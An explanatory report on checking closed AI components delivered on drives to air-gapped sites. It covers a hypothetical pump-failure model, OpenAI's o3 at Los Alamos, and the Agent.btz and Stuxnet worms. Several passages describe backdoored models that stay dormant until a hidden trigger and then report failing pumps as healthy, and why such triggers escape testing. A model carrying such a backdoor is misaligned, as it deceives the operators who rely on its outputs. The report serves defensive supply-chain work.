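# Closed-Source AI Components Delivered on Physical Media: Supply-Chain Risks and How Recipients Check Them

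## What a closed AI component is and what can go wrong when it arrives on a drive

A closed-source component is software or an AI model that a vendor supplies without the source code, training data or build process a customer would need to inspect how the vendor made it. Most closed AI models stay on the vendor's computers, and customers use them over the internet. But some organisations, such as defence laboratories, power stations and waterworks, have no outside connection on their most sensitive networks. To use a closed AI product on those networks, they need a complete copy on site. One way to deliver it is on removable media, such as USB drives, optical discs or portable disks.

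Sambi (2026), a vice president at Google, announced new ways to run the company's closed Gemini models in customers' own data centres, including a fully disconnected version. The software for a disconnected site travels on an external hard drive or thumb drive, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*.

A hypothetical water utility buys a model that detects when pumps are about to fail. The model takes in vibration, temperature and pressure readings and raises an alarm when they resemble the early stages of a fault. (*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cyber agency CISA wrote with Australian and other partners, includes a similar fictional purchase of a model that should predict generator failures 30 days ahead.) The vendor sends the model on a solid-state drive by courier. Two engineers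 at the utility are the receiving team, the people in the buying organisation who install the component and connect it to their own systems. They have no source code, no training data and no budget for an audit.

### What the drive holds, and what the vendor keeps

The drive holds an installer, a runtime and the model's weights. The installer is an ordinary program that copies the other files into place and changes the computer's settings. It runs once, usually with an administrator's powers, so a bad installer can do a lot of damage in a few minutes. The runtime is ordinary code that loads the weights and runs the model, and it keeps running for as long as the utility uses the product. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves, so the same runtime would flag different faults with different weights.

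Real deliveries are divided in much the same way. GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, publishes instructions for installing its AI features on a network with no internet access. The customer carries over several packages of program code, including a runtime of about 9 gigabytes, and a separate weights file of about 48 gigabytes. The model has 24 billion weights, so each one takes up two bytes. When GitLab updates its programs, the customer has to bring in the new versions but can keep the same weights. Unlike the pump vendor's model, this one is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it.

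The pump vendor may have legitimate reasons for keeping the rest back. Its code and trained model may be most of what it owns. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the London innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC, calls a model's intellectual property "extremely valuable" and therefore a target for theft and reverse engineering. The training data may also be confidential. To learn what a failing pump looks like, the model needed records from pumps that failed, and those pumps belonged to other utilities. CISA advises operators to guard this kind of data because process measurements can reveal what a site is doing. The vendor may well have promised those utilities that nobody else would see their data.

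Bigger developers also disclose little. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was 41, down 17 points from the year before, partly because several indicators had been made harder to meet. Companies did poorly on training data, including copyright, licences and personal information, any of which could lead to lawsuits against a developer. But some companies disclose much more and still do business. IBM scored 95, and companies that sell only to other businesses disclosed far more than the rest about what goes into their models, so a utility can at least ask a supplier for this information.

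The utility accepts drives because its pumps sit behind an air gap, which separates a computer or network from outside networks so that data enters only by a controlled transfer. Remote attackers can't log in over the internet, but the equipment still needs new software. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), a two-page guide from the US standards institute, lists firmware updates for isolated networks among the ordinary uses of portable drives. WaterISAC's *New NIST Guide for OT Environments* (2025), from the water industry's security body, describes such devices as useful to utilities but still dangerous. CISA suggests asking AI vendors whether their products can run on the premises without continuous internet access. A utility that follows good security advice may therefore receive AI software by courier, on a drive that will be carried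 across the air gap.

### Four questions for the receiving team

Before the engineers connect anything, they need answers to four separate questions:

1. Is the medium itself safe?
2. Are these the files the vendor sent?
3. Do the files contain malicious code?
4. Does the model have hidden behaviour?

Each calls for its own kind of check, and a busy team can easily let a pass on one stand in for the others.

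A clean antivirus scan doesn't rule out tampering with the software on a drive. Suppose the engineers plug the drive into a spare laptop, run a scan and find nothing. Scanning is a sensible start, since NIST treats any device from another organisation as untrusted and recommends scanning media before use. But even if the device is the plain storage drive it appears to be, someone at the courier's depot could have opened the package, altered the runtime and resealed the package. Antivirus programs are best at recognising malware that somebody has already catalogued, and a change written for this one delivery would not have been catalogued.

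So the engineers compare hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The files' hashes match the ones the vendor sent separately. The files also carry a valid digital signature, which shows that the holder of a particular key approved them. The engineers can therefore rule out tampering by the courier.

Hashes and signatures check a file only against its source, so they don't reveal anything that happened to it before publication. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance on AI supply chains from the cyber agencies of eight countries, published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre with its partners, makes this point. If malware got into the installer on the vendor's own machines, then the vendor hashed and signed the malware along with everything else.

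The team therefore has to look for malicious code in files it knows to be genuine. According to NCSC-NZ, the code could be in the packaging around the model, in a script that runs after installation, or in fragments among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan. Suppose the utility pays a specialist to take apart the installer and runtime, and the specialist finds nothing wrong. The weights file turns out to contain only numbers.

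The model can still have a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in software or a model and that stays inactive until a chosen input or circumstance, called the trigger, occurs. For example, somebody at the vendor could have trained the model to report every pump as healthy whenever one pressure gauge gives a certain odd sequence of readings. This backdoor would involve no malicious code. The runtime would do the arithmetic correctly, but the result would be wrong because somebody had trained the model's numbers to produce it. Researchers have built models of this kind in the laboratory.

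Nor can the engineers start at the other end and work back. A model that behaves perfectly can arrive inside an infected installer.

### Who could cause the harm

Four parties could tamper with the utility's drive: the vendor, an insider at the vendor, one of the vendor's own suppliers, or someone who intercepts the delivery. The hash and signature checks mainly address interception, because the other three can tamper with the files before the vendor signs anything. NIST counts transport between organisations as a risk in itself and recommends checking hashes when files pass from an integrator to a plant's owner.

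Outright sabotage is probably the least likely case, because a vendor that sabotaged its customers would risk its own business. Quieter misconduct is easier to imagine, such as an undisclosed function that sends data to the vendor when it finds a connection. CISA warns that when vendors aren't transparent, buyers may not learn of functions that make external connections. It also points out that a foreign supplier may have to follow its government's directions, even against the customer's interests.

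Insiders can tamper with a model without breaking in. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoored models, describes an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by manipulating code. Few details are public. Most of the other insider cases in the report involve people accused of stealing AI secrets, a different crime that requires much the same access.

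The pump vendor's own suppliers may be the hardest for the utility to think about, because it has never heard of them. The vendor may have started from somebody else's pre-trained model, bought labelled data from a contractor and used dozens of free code libraries. Plexal and GCSCC describe a 2022 attack in which a malicious package mimicked a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI, and took data from the computers of people who installed it. Buyers often can't see this far back in the supply chain. In a survey of 18 people before the workshop behind that study, 78% said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. With so few respondents, the figure is only a hint about other organisations.

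### Accidents and plain defects

Many things can go wrong without an attacker. For example, a technician at the vendor might copy the files using a laptop infected with an old virus that spreads indiscriminately, and the virus might copy itself to every drive the vendor ships. Nobody targeted the utility, but the infection may still stop its machines, or it may have no effect on them. A backdoor is different because somebody planted it for a purpose and took care to hide it.

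The component may also have ordinary defects. The model may have learned from poor data, or it may become less accurate as the plant changes, which engineers call drift. It may raise so many false alarms that operators stop paying attention. NCSC-NZ notes that low-quality training data, unlike deliberate poisoning, is not an intentional attack.

In practice, a planted backdoor can be hard to distinguish from an accidental flaw. Reese and colleagues report that models learn faulty shortcuts from their training data without an attacker's involvement, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger, and the programme's researchers call these flaws "natural" trojans. If the utility's model learned only from pumps in cool climates, it might miss every fault during a heatwave. To operators in the control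 room, that would look the same as a backdoor triggered by hot weather.

Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers had not yet turned up in real attacks. NCSC-NZ states that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but it doesn't name a case. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because detection methods are so poor. Even so, a utility that can afford only one precaution should probably guard against infected files rather than hidden triggers.

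### Why nobody can just read the weights

Programmers write source code for people to read as well as for machines to run. If a programmer wrote code to silence the alarm for pump 7, a patient reviewer could find the line that does it. Even without the source, a specialist can take a finished program apart and work out what it does. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the code-security company Semgrep, mainly argues that this isn't possible with AI models. The contrast is real, though Semgrep slightly understates how hard this is with ordinary software, since analyzing a large program can take months of expert work.

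To see why, start with a model small enough to read. Suppose it had just three weights and calculated

alarm score = 0.6 × vibration + 0.3 × temperature − 0.2 × flow,

with an alarm whenever the score passed 1. An engineer could look at that and see that vibration matters most and that strong flow counts as a good sign. A useful model has thousands or millions of weights in layers. The results of hundreds of sums like this one become the ingredients of hundreds more, with a further mathematical step in between that stops the whole thing collapsing into one simple formula. The numbers have no names or comments attached. A rule about pump 7 would not sit in any one of them. Training would have produced it through small shifts in a great many weights, most of which also help with the model's legitimate work.

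So the utility could have every number in the file and still not know what the model will do. The vendor's source code would help with only part of the problem. Some contracts provide for source escrow, in which the vendor deposits source code and related material with a third party, who releases it to the customer under agreed conditions. The engineers would then want proof of binary equivalence, meaning that the program on the drive is the one produced by building the source code they inspected. Escrow and binary equivalence help the engineers check the installer and the runtime. But the weights came from a training run, and the code for that run doesn't reveal what the model learned from data the utility has never seen.

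The remaining option is to watch the model work. The engineers can put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they run a product and observe it before connecting it to real systems, and feed it old readings from pumps whose outcomes they already know. This should expose a poorly made model fairly quickly. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays dormant until its trigger appears, and the engineers don't know which inputs to try. With 20 sensors and 100 distinguishable readings on each, there are 10<sup>40</sup> possible combinations at any one moment, not counting sequences over time.

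## An OpenAI model installed on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos

In 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where physicists designed the first atomic bombs, installed a closed AI model on an isolated supercomputer it uses for classified weapons research. The model came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In their announcements, both organisations described what scientists would do with the model, but neither explained how the laboratory checked what it received.

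### From the agreement to the launch

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 30 January 2025 that it would install OpenAI's latest "o-series" models on Venado, its newest supercomputer. These reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering. The laboratory said it would move Venado to a classified network and share it with scientists at the two other US nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

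At that point the choice of model was still open. OpenAI promised "o1 or another o-series model" in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), and said it would work with Microsoft, without explaining what Microsoft would contribute. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, OpenAI announced the deal at a Washington meeting with members of Congress and representatives of the new Trump administration, and presented it as support for American leadership. Most of the public record on this installation consists of announcements with a similar purpose, so it covers benefits in much more detail than procedures.

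Venado opened in April 2024, and in its first year scientists used it to study materials, disease treatments and the power grid. *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), dated 15 May, described the move to the classified network as under way. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the three laboratories, issued almost the same text but said only "o-series" (NNSA, 2025). OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before, so o3 was already a generation behind by the time of the announcement.

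The laboratory said scientists would use Venado to study subjects including the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats. The weapons work is largely simulation. The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests, and scientists now use the data from those tests to judge whether the remaining weapons would still work.

By late 2026 Los Alamos National Laboratory was reporting increased use of "super intelligence models" on Venado. "Super intelligence" here is only the new official term for artificial intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence* explains that an executive order of 29 September told US agencies to use the new term instead of the old one.

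### How the weights travelled

The fullest public account of the delivery is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote after visiting the laboratory in January 2026. Keating reported that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held o3's weights.

The story is plausible, but it rests on one report by Keating, who was not there in May and doesn't name the person who described the scene. The announcements from the laboratory, the NNSA and OpenAI don't mention the delivery. Keating did interview several senior people at Los Alamos who could have known about it, including Gary Grider, who runs its high-performance computing. Vox discloses that its parent company has a partnership agreement with OpenAI, but there is no obvious reason for anyone to invent the briefcases.

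The files were probably small enough to fit in one case. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but at two bytes per weight, the rate for GitLab's model in the previous section, even a trillion weights would take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. The guards were probably there to prevent theft, since anyone who copied the weights would have had one of OpenAI's most valuable products. The locks and guards also helped the laboratory by making it harder to swap the files on the road, but they could not prevent tampering before the cases were closed.

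Keating mentions only the weights, but the model also needed a runtime, where a conventional attacker would be most likely to put malicious code. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the runtime came in the same briefcases, came separately from Microsoft, or whether the laboratory assembled it from software it already had.

Vox says Venado moved to the secure network in August, three months after the briefcases arrived, and that scientists used the system for a wide range of research before then. The laboratory's May article describes the move as already in progress. If Vox is right, o3 may have run on a less sensitive network over the summer, which would have given the laboratory a chance to observe it before giving it access to nuclear secrets. But the Vox report doesn't make clear whether the early research involved o3 or only the computer.

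### What is public about inspection

OpenAI said that the nuclear security work would involve "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. Such a review might stop scientists from using o3 for something OpenAI considers too dangerous, but it wouldn't help the laboratory check whether the files were sound.

The laboratory had also worked with OpenAI before, assessing how well o1 could reason and studying whether advanced models might help someone make a biological weapon. That experience was surely useful, and it meant Los Alamos already knew the supplier. But o1 and o3 have different weights, so results from one don't carry over to the other. Tests of this kind also measure what a model can do when asked, so they would probably miss a backdoor.

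None of the announcements mentions comparing hashes, scanning the runtime for malware, testing in a sandbox or examining the weights. Vox doesn't cover these checks either, and officials would not let its reporter ask the model questions.

The laboratory may have run these checks without disclosing them. A nuclear weapons laboratory has good reason to keep its procedures secret, because a published list would show an attacker what to avoid, and press releases rarely describe malware scans. US agencies normally require a formal security authorisation before a computer system handles classified information, and Venado presumably went through one. That process would be a natural place to examine the runtime, but it is harder to guess what checks it would require for a weights file.

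With an OpenAI representative in the room, the two sides could easily have compared hashes to check whether the files were the ones OpenAI had sent. The laboratory would have needed OpenAI's help to trace the model's history much further back, because the company kept the training data and the records of the training run.

### How updates reach an isolated model

Los Alamos had its own arrangement with OpenAI, but other organisations can now buy closed models for disconnected sites more or less off the shelf. A customer's engineers can check the files on the drive and test how Google's offline version of Gemini behaves, but they can't see how Google made it.

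Customers can update the code in GitLab's offline product without replacing the weights. The model is open-weight, so a suspicious customer could also get a second copy from its publisher and compare the two, which a Gemini customer can't do because there is no public copy. Outside researchers can study the same file and warn everyone if they find a problem.

Suppose the pump vendor discovers that its model misses faults in hot weather. A customer with an internet connection could have a corrected version the next morning. For the isolated utility, the vendor has to copy the new version to a drive and send it by courier. The two engineers then have to scan the drive, compare the hashes and check the signature. Next, they should test the new version in a sandbox and install it at a time when the operators can manage without alarms. They should also keep the old version in case the new one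 is worse. This process could easily take weeks, so the correction might arrive after the hot weather has ended.

How much testing an update needs depends on which part has changed. A security fix to the runtime shouldn't change the model's outputs, so the engineers can mostly rely on their earlier results. New weights are in effect a new model, and a version that handles hot weather better may do worse on a pump that the old version handled well. The engineers would have to run their old readings through it again, and they still couldn't rule out a new backdoor.

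### What isolation buys, and what it costs

The main attraction of running o3 on a computer with no outside connection is that OpenAI can't use the internet to alter the model, switch it off or read what scientists type. Isolation also prevents any hidden function from sending data out over the internet. How much a vendor can do to a model after delivering it later became a central question in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

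Isolation from the internet does much less against a model that gives bad answers. A backdoor doesn't need the internet if its trigger is a phrase in a question or a pattern in the data, because users would supply the trigger without knowing it. At Los Alamos, the model would then give a physicist a wrong answer.

This isolation also makes it harder for the vendor to help. Under a later agreement with the Pentagon, by contrast, OpenAI stays connected to its model. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026), OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified network only through the cloud, on computers where the company still manages its own safeguards. It can keep running and updating classifiers, programs that watch for forbidden uses, and its staff with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI argued that this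 made its limits on military use easier to enforce.

So a vendor can sometimes stay involved with a system on a classified network. The Pentagon gets faster corrections in exchange for accepting the supplier's continued involvement. A customer that receives the weights on a drive is more independent, but its safeguards don't change after delivery until somebody brings in new ones. Nobody has published how often Los Alamos receives new safeguards, or whether it still uses o3.

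Vendors also hear about fewer faults. A weapons scientist whose conversation contains secrets can't attach it to a complaint to OpenAI, as an ordinary ChatGPT user could. One of OpenAI's cleared researchers might be able to look at it, but couldn't simply use it to train the next model.

Delays matter more as people come to rely on a product. Scientists at Los Alamos use o3 from their desktop computers like any chatbot, and demand was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," Grider told Vox. If the laboratory found a serious flaw in o3, it would have to either withdraw the model or leave it running until a replacement arrived.

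Some scientists lost access to Venado altogether when its move to the secure network cut off a number of research projects. Vox gives this as a big reason for building two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, a solution few organisations could use. One is for weapons research, probably Mission, and the other is for less sensitive science, but Vox doesn't specify which is which. NNSA (2026) says Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both around Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

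The laboratories are also developing their own models, which they can correct. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, the Sandia researcher Siva Rajamanickam says commercial language models often do badly on the laboratories' specialised questions because their makers had no access to the secret data. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have therefore built a prototype with federated learning, which trains one model on data kept in several places. Each laboratory trains a copy on its own data and shares only the updated weights. Software averages the three sets into a single model and sends it back for the next round. A memorandum between the laboratories sets the rules for transferring the weights.

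With a model like this, the laboratories know what data it was trained on and can retrain it when something goes wrong, without waiting for a vendor. But building the prototype took about a year, three national laboratories and some of the fastest computers in the world. Argonne National Laboratory, another Energy Department site, describes a less demanding option for everyone else. Genesis-Science-1 is a planned open model for scientific work, and its release will include the weights and a technical report. A laboratory could adapt such a model behind its own air gap, though it would still have to trust the original training.

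A customer with a closed model has to decide how often to accept updates. If the pump utility takes one a year, it may live with a known fault for months. Weekly updates would mean carrying 52 drives a year across the air gap and repeating the same checks on each, and the utility's two engineers would probably start to rush them. The drives are also a danger however good the model is, because malware has crossed air gaps on removable media before.

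## How Agent.btz and Stuxnet reached isolated networks on USB drives

In October 2008 the US military found Agent.btz, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), on its classified networks. In June 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company found Stuxnet, a worm designed to damage machinery at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Both worms reached isolated networks on USB drives. Neither case involved AI, but an organisation that accepts a model on a drive runs the same risk before anyone opens the files.

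### How Agent.btz spread

Agent.btz was fairly crude. When someone plugged an infected drive into a Windows computer, the Autorun feature could start the worm without a click. The worm then copied itself to any other drive used on that computer. Shachtman (2010) notes in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* that it belonged to the SillyFDC family, which the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk in 2007.

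The fullest account of the infection is *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), a Washington Post article based on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others who knew about the operation. The worm turned up on a NATO government's military computers in June 2008, and the Finnish security company F-Secure named it Agent.btz. Four months later, a young analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) noticed odd signals from a program inside SIPRNet, the network that the Defense and State departments use for secret material. The program was trying to contact its maker for instructions. The worm had also infected JWICS, a separate network for top-secret information.

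The official account of how Agent.btz got into U.S. military networks comes from William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary. In *Defending a New Domain*, Lynn (2010) wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which somebody inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. A Pentagon news report on one of his talks, *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, adds that the person was moving data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Lynn said that until then the Pentagon had believed nobody could break into its classified networks.

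Lynn's account of a single drive at a single base is more specific than anything investigators could confirm, though he may have had intelligence that he couldn't publish. Nakashima describes a likely scenario in which a soldier, official or contractor in Afghanistan, which had the most infections, used a drive at an internet café and then plugged it into a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, but never worked out which one came first.

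In both versions, the weak point was that someone with a legitimate reason to carry files across the air gap used a drive that had been connected to a less secure computer.

### Cleaning up

The worm kept sending a signal to request instructions, so the NSA decided to reply with an order to shut down. Its analysts insisted on a test first, because commanders in the field depended on other software on the same networks and a bad fix could have done more harm than the worm. On Saturday 25 October, a day after the NSA's director learned of the breach, they loaded a server into a truck and drove it to a nearby office of the agency that runs the military's long-distance networks. They started a program that recognised the worm's signal and answered with the order, and the worm shut down.

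This didn't remove the worm from the computers it had already infected. Technicians had to take those machines offline, clean them and reformat their hard drives. Another NSA unit searched foreign networks for new variants so that defenders could prepare for them. According to Nakashima, the military's offensive cyber unit proposed ways to attack the worm on other people's computers, including in other countries. Senior officials rejected the proposals because they saw the worm as espionage and didn't think that justified such an aggressive response.

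According to an award citation in the official history of JTF-GNO, the military task force that oversaw the clean-up, the threat put more than 2.5 million computers at risk, and the task force worked with organisations in 99 countries. Lynn put the military's total at seven million computing devices, so over a third were at risk. The military has never published how many were actually infected, and may not have known. General Kevin Chilton, the head of Strategic Command, said he asked how many computers were on the network and couldn't get an answer in over a month.

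Accounts of how long it took also differ. The citation covers four months, from 26 October 2008 to 26 February 2009, and Nakashima's sources say new infections subsided in early 2009. Shachtman reports nearly 14 months of stop-and-go work. The accounts are compatible if the emergency ended that winter and technicians spent the rest of the year finding leftover copies on machines and drives.

### Whether it stole anything, and for whom

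The makers of Agent.btz built it to find documents and send them out, but there is no public evidence that it succeeded. Officials told Nakashima that they found no sign that the worm had reached a master computer or put secret documents in enemy hands. But an officer who took part in the clean-up told Shachtman that it was unclear how much information the worm had collected and whether any had got out. SIPRNet and JWICS had only very limited connections to the public internet, which would have made it hard for anyone outside to control the worm or collect what it found.

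USB drives can also carry data out of an isolated network. Agent.btz saved data from infected systems in a file on USB drives. Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky, reported that a later spying program called Red October searched drives for exactly that file. A drive carried back out of a secure room could therefore have taken some data with it, though this doesn't show that anyone recovered American secrets.

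It is also unclear who made the worm. US officials suspected Russian intelligence almost from the start, and Russia called the accusation "groundless". Lynn told Shachtman that the worm "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" but wouldn't say which one. Some of the officers who fought it doubted that a state was responsible, partly because the attack was feeble. Others who spoke to Nakashima thought that Russian organised crime could have made it, or that somebody could have adapted Russian code.

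The technical evidence points to Russian speakers but doesn't identify their employer. Turla, another spying program, used the same log file names as Agent.btz. Aleks Gostev, a Kaspersky expert quoted by Security Affairs, didn't consider this enough to prove a common origin, since the names were public by then and anybody could have copied them.

### A ban, then rules

On 15 November 2008, Strategic Command suspended the use of memory sticks, thumb drives and camera cards with immediate effect. BetaNews' *DoD responds to elderly worm by yanking removable media* (2008) quotes the memo, which covered the military's unclassified network, and cites a Wired report that the ban extended to SIPRNet. The ban was the most controversial order of the operation. Officers in Iraq and Afghanistan relied on drives to share combat imagery and reports, which probably helps explain why the worm had spread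 so widely there.

The ban lasted until February 2010. Garamone reports in *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans* that the order replacing it allowed only devices the government had bought and inventoried. Nobody could use a personal drive on a military computer, or a military drive on an outside computer without approval. Commands had to appoint people to decide who could use drives, and auditors would check users and drives at random. Strategic Command also sent small kits of scanning hardware and software to units in the field, starting with Afghanistan.

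FCW's *DOD details strict flash drive rules* (2010) reports that people could use even approved drives only as a last resort, when no authorised network could do the job. *Thumb drives/flash media still prohibited on Air Force network* (Hoggatt, 2010) reports that the Air Force kept its own ban until it had written its own procedures. Strategic Command's deputy commander expected that some units wouldn't go back to flash drives, because they had learned to manage without them.

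The episode also helped create US Cyber Command. In June 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the military to merge its scattered cyber task forces, and the new command began work in May 2010. Keith Alexander, who ran both the NSA and the new command, called Agent.btz "a great catalyst". But Shachtman notes that senior officers had been considering a merger before the worm appeared, so it mostly sped up a change that was already coming.

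Lynn says the reorganisation made possible what the Pentagon calls active defence. Part of this is scanning traffic where military networks meet the internet, which would not have caught a worm carried in on a USB drive. The other part is searching for intruders inside the military's own networks, which is how the NSA had found Agent.btz. According to the task force's history, the improved defences soon proved effective against Conficker, another fast-spreading worm, which had "negligible effects" on the military. This is some evidence that the defences worked, although the task force was judging its own work.

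### How Stuxnet got from a drive to a controller

Much factory machinery is controlled by programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that open valves and set motor speeds. Engineers write a controller's program on a Windows computer and load it onto the controller. At the Natanz enrichment plant in Iran, they used a Siemens product called Step 7. Stuxnet's makers could therefore reach a controller by infecting a computer that an engineer would later connect to it, without getting a USB drive near the controller itself.

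The main technical account comes from three Symantec researchers, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*. The attack went through the following stages:

1. Somebody plugged an infected drive into a Windows computer. In the 2010 versions, it was enough to open the drive's folder, because of a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons. Microsoft didn't know about the flaw, so there was no fix.
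2. Stuxnet spread to other computers on the local network, and to more drives. It also copied itself into Step 7 project files, the folders in which engineers keep their work on a particular plant.
3. On a computer with Step 7, it took over the component that passes messages between that software and the controller.
4. When the controller's set-up matched the intended target, Stuxnet added its own instructions to the controller's program. If an engineer read the program back to check it, Stuxnet removed those instructions from what appeared on the screen.

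The last of these steps matters for anyone who inspects a delivered product. The engineer used the right tool to check the right controller, but found nothing wrong because the computer was already infected.

Each copy of Stuxnet kept a list of the computers it had passed through, and Symantec gathered these lists from about 3,000 infected machines (Findings From the Field, *Symantec dossier updated v14*, 2011). The researchers traced 12,000 infections back to five organisations in Iran that the attackers had hit between June 2009 and May 2010 (McCaney, *Symatec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilites*, 2011). Kaspersky later identified the five as industrial automation and equipment companies. The attackers seem to have infected the plant's suppliers and waited for one of them to carry the worm inside, although nobody has publicly identified the drive or laptop that did it.

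*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, found that an older version of Stuxnet was circulating by November 2007 and spread only through infected Step 7 projects. A contractor could have brought it into the plant with the files the plant had asked for.

### The stolen certificates

Stuxnet installed drivers, small programs that run in the most trusted part of Windows, to hide its files and restart with the computer. Windows can warn about or block drivers from unknown sources, but Stuxnet's drivers carried valid digital signatures from Realtek, a well-known Taiwanese chip company. After the certificate authority cancelled Realtek's certificate in July 2010, researchers found a related driver signed with the key of JMicron, another Taiwanese chip company.

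Neither company had approved the files. Somebody had obtained their private signing keys, probably by theft, but the method has never become public. The signatures made the drivers look like routine hardware software to Windows and to some security products, which helped Stuxnet go unnoticed for about a year. Revoking a certificate is less useful against malware on an isolated computer, because the computer doesn't receive the revocation until somebody brings in an update.

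### What it did to the centrifuges

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it extremely fast in a thin tube. The plant set the speed through frequency converters, which control the electrical supply to the motors. Stuxnet looked for controllers connected to at least 33 converters from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, and running within a range of high speeds that few other industries use. It did not change the program on any other controller.

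The centrifuge motors at Natanz normally ran at about 1,064 hertz. After monitoring them for nearly two weeks, Stuxnet raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, close to the limit the centrifuge tubes could survive. It then restored the normal speed, did nothing for about four weeks, and slowed the motors almost to a standstill, at 2 hertz, for 50 minutes. The Iranian centrifuges often broke down anyway, and the long gaps between attacks made the failures Stuxnet caused look like the result of bad parts or poor maintenance.

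The operators saw normal readings throughout. Stuxnet contained two attacks, which hid themselves in different ways. The attack on the valves that control the flow of gas came from the 2007 version and was not active in later ones. Langner (2011), a German specialist in industrial security, found that this attack fed the controller's legitimate program recorded data from normal operation, so the program kept reacting to conditions that no longer existed. Symantec confirmed this, though Findings From the Field notes that the two teams disagreed about other parts of the code.

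The speed attack used a simpler trick. In his longer study, *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Langner explains that the operators' screens took their figures from the controller's memory, which its normal program kept up to date. Stuxnet paused that program during an attack, so the screens kept showing the last normal speed.

This would also be a problem for the pump model, which assesses pumps from readings that may have passed through a controller. An attacker who falsified those readings could make the model classify a failing pump as healthy, even if no one had tampered with the model itself. To detect the false readings, the utility would need a separate sensor that is not wired to the controller.

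### Infections and damage

Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers by 29 September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran, according to Falliere and colleagues. Almost none were attached to the controllers it targeted, so the worm did their owners little harm beyond having to remove it.

The damage at Natanz is much harder to measure. In December 2010, Albright, Brannan and Walrond, of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, asked whether Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. They relied on international inspectors' counts, which showed that Iran had taken about that many out of service in late 2009 or early 2010. The inspectors couldn't establish why the centrifuges had failed. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted only to problems with "a limited number" of them.

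Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme vary even more. David Sanger reported in the New York Times in 2012 that Stuxnet was a joint American and Israeli operation, which neither government has formally acknowledged. He wrote that internal US estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that other experts were sceptical. Officials who had backed the operation had an obvious interest in a high estimate. Barzashka (2013) argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the evidence of serious harm was circumstantial and that Iran's enrichment capacity grew over the same period. It seems likely that Iran lost several hundred centrifuges, but much less certain that its programme was delayed by two years.

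### Why one worm needed a way out

Agent.btz and Stuxnet both spread widely, although people often describe Stuxnet as having hit a single target. Agent.btz did the same thing on every computer it reached, whereas Stuxnet was designed to sabotage only one particular installation. A test of Stuxnet on an ordinary controller, however long, would therefore have shown no damage.

The air gap also affected them differently. Agent.btz had to send information out to be useful to its makers, and the NSA detected it when it tried to contact them. Stuxnet could contact its makers where it had an internet connection, but it carried everything it needed for the sabotage, so it could work behind the air gap without sending or receiving a message.

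A backdoored model would be more like Stuxnet than Agent.btz, because it could also do harm without an internet connection. Monitoring a network for suspicious outgoing traffic is a good way to detect spyware, but it would do very little against Stuxnet or a backdoored model.

### Current rules, and how common infected drives are

Few industrial sites can do without removable media, so the advice has moved from bans to controlled use. NIST's 2025 guidance resembles the military's 2010 rules in many ways. An organisation should buy and label its own drives, store them securely and let only named people use them for stated purposes. It should block unneeded USB ports with software settings or even epoxy, and turn off Autorun. Computers should run only approved files, a control called allowlisting. When staff only need to read files from a drive, they should write-protect it.

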